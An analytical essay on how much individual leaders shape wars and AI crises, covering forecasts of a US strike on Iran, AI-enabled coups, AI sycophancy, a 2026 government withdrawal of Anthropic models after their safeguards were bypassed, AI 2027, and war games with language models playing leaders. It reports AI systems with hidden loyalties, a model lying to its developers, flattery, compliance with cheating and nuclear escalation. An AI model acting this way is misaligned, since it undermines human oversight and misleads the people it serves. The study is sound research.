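A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For a strike by the end of March, Sentinel's first estimate scores (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27, Polymarket's 0.16 and Sentinel's second 0.12. The later forecasts had more information, so the scores don't show which forecaster was better. Sempere later compared Sentinel's 66% with a Polymarket figure of 20.5%, but the 20.5% is hard to reconcile with the 60% that MNI reported for the same deadline five days earlier.

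Forecasts of a US attack on Iran mostly followed the movement of ships and aircraft. Metaculus' *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?* drew 402 forecasters and lists eleven reasons for or against an attack, such as the military build-up, the weakness of the Iranian government and the failure of talks. Only one reason concerns a leader's personal motives, namely Netanyahu's need for a success before an election, and none concerns Trump's beliefs. As before the invasion of Ukraine, tracking military movements worked well enough for forecasting a few weeks ahead.

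Trump himself gave one clue that was more reliable than forecasters assumed. On 19 February he hinted that he would decide within ten days, and he attacked nine days later. Sentinel's team had noted the hint but cautioned against taking him literally, and gave only a 38% chance of a strike by 8 March.

Predictions about the war itself look worse. Trump had said it would end within six weeks, and before it began Sentinel's forecasters generally agreed that the United States did not want a long campaign. On 2 March they gave Iran's government a 45% chance of falling by the end of the year. According to Ynet, in late August the Revolutionary Guards still controlled the country, the war had no clear end, and 18 American service members and an estimated 3,000 Iranians had died.

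The records of the meetings that led to the decision are secret, and Netanyahu's side of the story has come mainly through American officials. Outsiders can't tell whether Israel would have gone ahead alone, or whether a flat refusal from Caine or Rubio would have changed Trump's mind.

### Crises that nobody remembers

In Iraq, Ukraine and Iran, the leader who ordered the attack expected a much easier success than he got. Such a mistake can eliminate Fearon's bargaining range. Advisers or foreign governments doubted the optimistic view each time, so a general lack of information did not force the mistake. Who led also seems to have affected the kind of force used more than whether there was a confrontation. Gore would probably have confronted Iraq, another Russian president would probably have put pressure on Ukraine, and Vance might have ordered limited strikes on Iran.

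But five famous cases are a poor sample. Historians study them because they ended in war or nearly did, and because a dramatic decision by one person makes a good story. Suppose bold leaders turn 10% of their confrontations into wars and cautious leaders 2%, and that each group faces 100 confrontations. Bold leaders will have ten wars and cautious leaders two, so someone who studied only the wars would find bold leaders in five cases out of six. The same proportion would appear if boldness made no difference and bold leaders simply faced five times as many confrontations. A researcher would need to count the confrontations that stayed peaceful, which few people write books about, to tell the two explanations apart.

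Crises that an unusual leader defused are especially easy to miss because they leave no war for historians to explain. In November 2008, gunmen from a Pakistani militant group killed 166 people in Mumbai. Shivshankar Menon, then India's most senior diplomat, later wrote that he had pressed for immediate, visible retaliation, but Prime Minister Manmohan Singh decided against it. In 2019, after a bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, Narendra Modi sent aircraft to strike inside Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers fought an air battle the next day. Singh's restraint may have prevented a war in 2008, but the attacks and the politics were different, so the comparison is rough.

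## Whether advanced AI gives leaders more or less room

Singh overruled his most senior diplomat in 2008, and Kennedy set aside a provisional agreement to bomb a missile site in Cuba. Each could do so because nobody around him could force a different decision. Advanced AI could give leaders more or less room to act on their own judgement. More room would make a leader's idiosyncrasies matter more but would not necessarily make a crisis more likely, because cautious leaders can use it too.

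### Missing rules, short deadlines and secrecy

No government has an established doctrine for what to do when a rival seems close to superintelligence. When a technology is this new, a leader's preference can become policy. In July 1948 the American armed forces asked for custody of the country's atomic bombs. The law let President Harry Truman decide, and he left the bombs with a civilian agency.

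Psychologists argue more generally that personality affects behaviour more in "weak situations", where rules and incentives leave people unsure what to do. The evidence is mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation into the Moderating Effects of Situational Strength* (Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio, 2009) found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations with fewer constraints. But *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009) reviewed the research and found little direct support for the idea. Nobody has tested the idea on heads of government.

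Short decision times might also enlarge a leader's role. An AI-run cyberattack could do its damage in minutes, leaving no time to convene a cabinet. Laboratory evidence doesn't clearly support the common fear that hurry would make leaders reckless. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) had people choose between gambles with and without a time limit. Under time pressure, people took fewer risks when they stood to lose money and about the same risks when they stood to gain. It seems more plausible that a short deadline matters because it excludes people who would have objected. It could also take choices away from the leader, as in 1914, when Moltke had only one plan ready for Wilhelm II.

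Similarly, secrecy reduces the number of people who can advise a leader. Truman got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb thirteen days after he became president, so even the vice president had been kept out of the debate. A government with a decisive lead in AI would have the same reasons to tell few people. Jost's research suggests that its leader would then get worse advice, because fewer agencies could check each other's claims. Having few advisers can give a leader more freedom, but it can also give those advisers more control over the leader. Truman depended heavily on the few officials who already knew about the bomb. The evidence is historical, and no experiment separates the two effects.

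### Staff who cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 the hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this restraint. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later relies on. A small group could also keep the strongest models for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues worry about democracies as well as dictatorships, since an elected president could use such systems to dismantle checks on presidential power from within.

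Suppose an order needs ten people to carry it out, each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The probability that the order goes ahead is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If AI systems that always comply replace eight of the ten, the probability rises to 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 81%.

But AI systems might not always comply. If copies of one model filled all ten posts, they would probably all make the same choice, so the order would depend on one decision instead of ten. A model that refused such orders more than 65% of the time would restrain the leader better than the ten people did, and unlike them, it would have no family to threaten. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the strongest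 systems.

One set of experiments bears on whether AI refuses less often than people do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid people according to die rolls that an agent reported for them. When the instructions were to cheat outright, language models complied much more often than human agents. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old and the stakes were small, so the result is only weak evidence about how a model would respond to an order to arrest a legislature.

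The case that AI could enable coups otherwise rests on argument rather than evidence. One objection is that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with enough control to seize power for itself. That risk might deter a leader who could retire safely, but probably not one who expected to go to prison after leaving office.

AI could give a leader more influence over a crisis even without a coup. If AI systems could plan a strike, choose the targets and assess the likely response, a president would need fewer of the officials who might resign, leak or explain why the plan would fail.

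### Flattery and malevolence

AI advisers may also tell leaders what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

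If leaders react in the same way, AI flattery would push hawks and doves further apart by making each more confident. But these participants were ordinary people discussing personal disputes, and leaders already have human flatterers. Putin's Security Council, for example, agreed with him in February 2022 without any help from AI. Flattering software would probably change more in a government where officials still argue with the leader.

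Giving leaders more room is most dangerous when they are malevolent. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They argue that such people could do even more harm with advanced technology, including by making international conflicts worse. Later writers add that malevolent people seem more likely to seek power, and treat malevolence more as something that raises the risk of many kinds of disaster than as a separate kind of disaster.

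This argument also relies on history. Hitler and Stalin show that malevolent people can reach the top, but we can't tell from lists of the worst dictators how many leaders with similar traits did little damage. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers guide 80,000 Hours rates the problem only "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities. The argument matters for forecasting even if such leaders are rare. In the earlier example of twenty possible leaders, one accounted for more than half of the risk, and AI that removed the checks on that leader would raise the share further.

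### Dependence on companies and experts

Leaders cannot build advanced AI themselves, and the people who can may object to how a government uses it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a contract dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose". When talks failed, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had received before.

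The government lost a leading supplier when the company refused, but it could still use AI in those ways by turning to other suppliers. Dependence on companies limits a leader only if the other suppliers are much worse or also refuse. Technical experts may have more influence, since a president needs them to judge whether a model is safe. Both claims rest on cases like this one, not on experiments.

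### Better information and similar advice

In Iraq, Ukraine and Iran, leaders expected easier wars than they got, so better information might have brought their decisions closer to those a replacement would have made. Some experiments suggest AI can help people form more accurate beliefs. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave nearly 1,000 people forecasting questions and found that a language-model assistant improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, found that a conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the change lasted at least two months.

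But better information helps only if leaders accept it, and Trump attacked Iran despite his intelligence officials' warnings. Better information also doesn't stop a real shift in power. If a rival is about to pull ahead, an accurate forecast strengthens the case for attacking.

AI could also make leaders more alike by giving them the same advice. In the earlier example, a state attacks if its leader expects the rival's chance of winning to rise above two-thirds. The estimates of its possible leaders are spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.70, so a third of them would attack. Suppose each leader moves halfway towards an AI adviser's estimate. If that estimate is 0.65, the leaders' estimates run from 0.625 to 0.675 and only a sixth would attack. If it is 0.70, they run from 0.65 to 0.70 and two-thirds would attack. The leaders differ less in both cases, but in the second the risk of war is double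 what it was without the adviser. If every leader adopted the adviser's estimate, the choice of leader would stop mattering and the decision to attack would depend on the adviser's error.

Experimental evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, found that stories written with AI ideas were more alike than stories written without them. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a similar loss of diversity in forecasts and did not consistently find one.

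People also differ in how much they listen to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Familiarity with AI could therefore become a new source of differences between leaders, even if every government bought the same system.

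### Pressure from a race

Competition might leave leaders little choice whatever their advisers tell them. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins." In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, explains that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe but find it hard to act together because they also see AI as a way to compete.

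The argument is the same as Waltz's, and it too can rule out some choices without leaving only one. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. If competition fully determined their decisions, neither company would have slowed down. No experiment comes close to testing how much room a race between nuclear powers would leave leaders, so the decisions of 2026 are more useful evidence.

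### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 21 May Trump was due to sign an executive order to set up a voluntary review of powerful AI models before release. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and mentioned America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken to his adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk since the previous evening. Musk denied influencing the decision. Semafor credits the industry's success partly to allies among Trump's economic officials and in the vice-president's office.

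On 2 June Trump signed a similar order after all, with a review period of 30 days instead of 90. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Ten days after the signing, his government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models.

The trouble began when Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June as a safer version of its Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call about something else with White House officials. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

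On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, even one on Anthropic's own staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline that night. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

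The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter did not explain the security concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Either way, the deadline was the officials' choice, since nothing in the technology required an answer that afternoon.

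Trump was personally involved. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick called Amodei "at the direction of President Trump". But the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, and Amazon and Bessent prompted a decision. Trump seems to have approved a course that others had prepared.

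Kamala Harris would have had the same intelligence agencies and presumably the same call from Amazon. But she would probably not have inherited a feud with Anthropic, and she might have kept Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blames the administration's "almost vibes-based" approach on its failure to prepare or hire experts. His work for Biden may color his view, but the absence of clear rules is well documented. Harris would quite likely have demanded a fix, but an abrupt worldwide withdrawal seems much less likely under her.

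JD Vance is harder to judge. People in his office had helped stop the May order, so he might have acted more slowly, but with the same cabinet he would have heard the same case for acting. The result also depends on whether the replacement takes over in January 2025 or on 11 June 2026, since Trump had appointed many of the people who shaped the decision.

Trump's statements soon diverged from his government's actions. After meeting Amodei at a summit in France, he told Axios (2026) on 19 June that he had seen Anthropic as a security threat "a week ago, maybe", but no longer did. The Miami Herald noted that the export controls were still in force. Lutnick lifted them only on 30 June, after the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. A forecaster who relied on the president's change of mood would have expected the models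 back too soon. The administration also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the restrictions.

The episode gives some support to several of the mechanisms above. Without settled rules, officials could improvise a ban in about a day. Secrecy helped them, as the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Herrera and Nolan interviewed, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic complied within five hours, long before any court could have ruled. Experts then had a large say in how the ban ended. The race with China constrained Trump less than his words implied. In May he put off a voluntary review to protect America's lead, but in June he took two of the country's best models off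 the market for almost three weeks.

This was a dispute between a government and a company, not an international crisis. It shows how freely an American president can act on AI at home, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he would risk a war over it.

### The Washington summit in September

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. Hours earlier Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said publicly that it must remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two had jointly addressed warnings that AI might threaten humanity.

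According to China's official account, Trump spoke quite differently in private. In its summary of his remarks, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), he agreed that the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". Beijing had an interest in presenting him that way, and Washington had not yet published its own account.

The governments then did slightly more than Trump's post suggested. They set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the fact sheet did not define an incident, and the announcement does not show that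 anyone would use the channel in a crisis. Australia had ordinary ways to reach OpenAI and still heard about the Medicare breach months late.

Officials had prepared much of this. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks before the summit, where the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Companies also contributed. In the week of the summit, ABC News reported that OpenAI had called on governments and infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns. Misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents had helped to show why such channels might be useful.

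Another American president would probably have agreed to something similar. Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's clearest personal contribution was the name "super intelligence", which both governments agreed to use for the technology. A Democrat might have asked for more, such as a definition of an incident, but could not have made Beijing accept it.

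The same test is harder to apply to Xi because he has led his party since 2012, and China's whole policy on advanced AI has developed under him. Li Qiang, the premier, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025, which suggests that a successor from the current leadership would also talk about cooperation. But Li was presenting Xi's policy and could hardly have contradicted it. China also depends on foreign chips, so any general secretary would have reason to favour cooperation over export controls. Xi's statements are therefore weak evidence of his own beliefs about AI.

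### Shenzhen in November

When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated his warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Bessent said the next day that they had privately agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that involve AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

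The agreement is less firm than it sounds. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major" military actions, and a human who approves an AI's recommendation in ten seconds might count as involved. The agreement extends what Biden and Xi had agreed about nuclear weapons, so a different president could well have made it, and forecasters can infer little from it about how either leader would act in a crisis.

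Trump and Xi were unusually friendly in person, but the disputes over chips remained. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over such restrictions, though he now insisted that everyone was following Trump's instructions. A forecast based on the leaders' friendship would have missed the new restrictions.

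Rivalry with China explains much of American policy on chip exports. Biden imposed sweeping controls in 2022, and almost any president in 2026 would have kept some of them. The details have depended more on who was in office. Biden's rules barred sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them, after Nvidia had lobbied for access to the Chinese market. Harris would probably have kept the ban. The change has had less effect than it might have, because Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chips.

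## How AI scenarios and war games represent leaders

Analysts cannot observe a superintelligence crisis, so they write scenarios and run war games. Few of these vary a leader's character, which limits what forecasters can learn from them about the risks particular leaders pose.

### Deterrence between states

Like Waltz, Hendrycks and colleagues begin their deterrence argument with states that no higher authority protects. Superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly", enough power to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Its rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control of its AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control, so rivals have a reason to stop the project either way.

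Rivals could stop a government from gaining a monopoly on AI. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it. A government that understands this should expect sabotage and decide not to seek a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat each rival state as a single actor when they move from what rivals could do to what they would do. They write that a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". In practice, a leader and a few advisers would hold that belief, and people disagree about which risks are acceptable. The paper's historical example of a limit on acceptable risk came from one man, the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked him how large a chance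 of igniting the atmosphere they should accept, and Compton said three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10%.

They also say that deterrence requires keeping dangerous AI in the hands of "rational actors" and away from terrorists and rogue regimes. But deterrence can fail between rational leaders if one of them is unsure what the other would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A gains 100 if it completes its project, loses 100 if state B sabotages it, and gets 0 if it holds back. If A's leader is certain that B would sabotage the project, A holds back and there is no crisis. If A's leader sees only a 40% chance of sabotage, going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. That is better than 0, so A goes ahead and risks sabotage.

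*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives deterrence qualified support as a possible way to prevent a race, but raises several objections. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and they would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

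Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They recommend preparing better cyberattacks and building data centres far from cities, and they want rival powers to make clear in advance how they would escalate. These measures would help prevent a war that began through a misunderstanding, but they would do less to stop a leader who understood the risks of escalation and still preferred to strike.

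### The decisions in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes individual decisions in much more detail. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and an unnamed president. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Later, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, perhaps to hide that it doesn't have the goals they intended. The news leaks, and the company's leaders and senior officials must choose whether to keep using the AI or return to a weaker model.

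The evidence against the AI is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. The people deciding would also lose a lot of power by slowing down. In one ending they carry on, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down and humans keep control, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin with the same balance of power, so the scenario implies that structural factors do not determine the outcome. It shows why the decision whether to slow down matters. But because both endings also begin with the same people in charge, it does not test whether a different president or chief executive would have been more likely to slow down.

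Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times until the story seemed plausible. They finished the racing ending first, then added a second ending partly to show a more hopeful outcome. Their goal was predictive accuracy, but a forecaster should not treat the two endings as equally likely or assume they cover all the possibilities.

The team has since revised parts of the story. By early 2026 several American companies were competing for the lead, so *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. With competitors that close, a cautious chief executive would presumably have less power to slow the field. The new scenario also diverges from the original at the point where OpenBrain shut down its misaligned model. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)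 moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier.

In July, Kokotajlo's team also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verifiable deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Plan A describes what the team thinks should happen, so it is not evidence that any particular president would agree to such a deal.

Vice-President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If he became president and faced a choice like the one in the scenario, he might remember what happened in each ending. A scenario that is read by the people it describes can change what they do, which makes its accuracy harder to judge afterwards.

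### Exercises that stop before the president decides

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. For two hours, ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security. They hear about a crisis and recommend a response, then learn how the crisis has developed and advise again.

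Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company says it has already reached AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

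The players all faced the same crisis, so their own beliefs seem to explain much of the disagreement. This is some evidence that replacing one adviser could change the advice a president receives. It doesn't show how large the change would be, because the findings describe discussions and don't measure the effect of particular beliefs.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop it spreading,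 which would be hard to do while also preparing for conflict with China.

In the second half of the exercise, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then, a president who had blamed China might have started a confrontation with the country whose help was most needed. A leader's willingness to wait for better evidence could therefore matter a great deal in such a crisis.

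*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of published results, from ten runs with 119 players. In the scenario, a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or go after particular groups. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases.

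In these exercises, the committee advises a president, but nobody plays the president. Smith and colleagues asked players to represent the interests of their assigned office, but did not expect them to imitate anyone who had held it. Neither their report nor RAND's summaries of the other two scenarios mentions a run that varied the president. Political conditions match those of the current year unless the scenario changes them, so players presumably imagine the sitting president.

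The exercises leave out the step between advice and decision, which can be important, as it was for Kennedy over Cuba and Trump over Iran. Girven says they are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict, and they suit that purpose well. A forecaster could use them to learn what options a president might hear, but would need other evidence to estimate which one the president would choose.

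### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, the players make the final decisions. Most games have 8 to 12 players, usually split into four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Two or three people therefore decide for the United States. In each turn, a team divides its effort among areas of AI research and takes up to two policy actions, which it can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

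*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. In these games, companies usually sided with their own governments, and races often ended with the losing side using military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI.

The American presidency could also change hands during a game. The facilitators found that elections disrupted American strategy, and that a shift of power to the right could set back AI policy. China's policy was generally more consistent. These games come closer than any other exercise discussed here to replacing a leader mid-crisis, but an election that brings in the other party changes more than the leader.

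Even American players had trouble switching quickly between Democratic and Republican presidents. The games understated the effect of a new president if players kept playing much as before, and overstated it if they fell back on a caricature of the other party.

Another reason for caution is that the three facilitators helped to design the game, ruled on the results of players' actions and co-wrote the review. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The recurring stories may therefore reflect what people in that field already expect. The facilitators say running the games has made them much more worried about a war over AI, but this is weak evidence that one is likely.

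### Language models in the leader's chair

Human players are expensive and slow, so some researchers now use language models to play. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave the same fictional crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts and to three OpenAI models, the latest of which was GPT-4o. The experts worked in 48 teams, while each model simulated whole teams by itself. Both the experts and the models advised a president whose orders and later decisions were scripted.

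There were 21 possible actions, and the models chose 9 to 16 of them about as often as the experts did. But telling a model that every member of its team was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference to its choices. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed. These models are now obsolete, so the result doesn't show that current ones would ignore an assigned personality.

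The human teams, by contrast, seem to have differed in lasting ways. Teams that acted aggressively in the first half of the game had a 94% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had first tried to calm the crisis. A team's early choices did not affect the scenario it faced later, so the gap probably reflects differences between the teams, though some players may have wanted to look consistent.

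In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. One state's leader, President Alpha, was young, cautious and concerned about his image. The other, Premier Beta, was unpredictable and took large risks. The leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Payne based the two states loosely on the early Cold War.

Each model played both leaders in different games and kept its own style in either role. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities and ended in 16 turns. Payne concludes that the identity of the player mattered more than the balance of power. The games are a reasonable test of whether replacing one language model with another changes the outcome, although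 21 games is a small number.

Payne's war game cannot separate the effect of a leader's assigned personality from that of the state's forces, because Premier Beta always led the state with the larger army and President Alpha always led the one with more nuclear weapons. The models referred to their profiles when they explained their moves. Gemini, for example, described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But to find out whether the profile changed a model's choices, Payne would have had to give the same model a different profile while it led the same state.

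The models also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. This table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it became far more aggressive and won most games when there was one. Its behavior in games without deadlines was therefore a very poor guide to how it would act under one. The scenarios with deadlines also involved more desperate situations, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change.

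### Goals, profiles and real leaders

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne suggests that the models' training may explain this. The rules probably also contributed, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game.

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supports the idea that a game's design matters. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a longstanding border dispute. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version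 only a few times, so they can't be sure of the cause.

If they are right, whoever writes a simulated leader's goals decides much of what that leader will do. The result fits the view that leaders' aims matter, since a real leader who insisted on settling a dispute might also be more dangerous. But it doesn't help a forecaster find out what a real leader's aims are.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The instructions gave Putin's government the most weight in each decision but omitted Putin's personality and appetite for risk.

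ChatGPT played a steady, calculating Russia. It blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coast guard ships, cut oil exports and invented a legal justification that the attachés found awkward to answer. But it never made a nuclear threat, and it once proposed an environmental conference. Experts on Russia thought the real government would be more volatile and more willing to take risks. ChatGPT's restraint was partly due to its instructions, which penalised escalation.

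Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader, which might make the play look more realistic. But if an analyst writes in the profile that Putin reacts sharply to humiliation, and the simulated Putin then does so, the game has only reproduced the analyst's opinion. It could still help by showing what that opinion implies in a complicated situation.

Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing Putin might invade Ukraine for the same reason. This makes it hard to test simulated leaders on past crises, because a model's training data may include how those crises ended.

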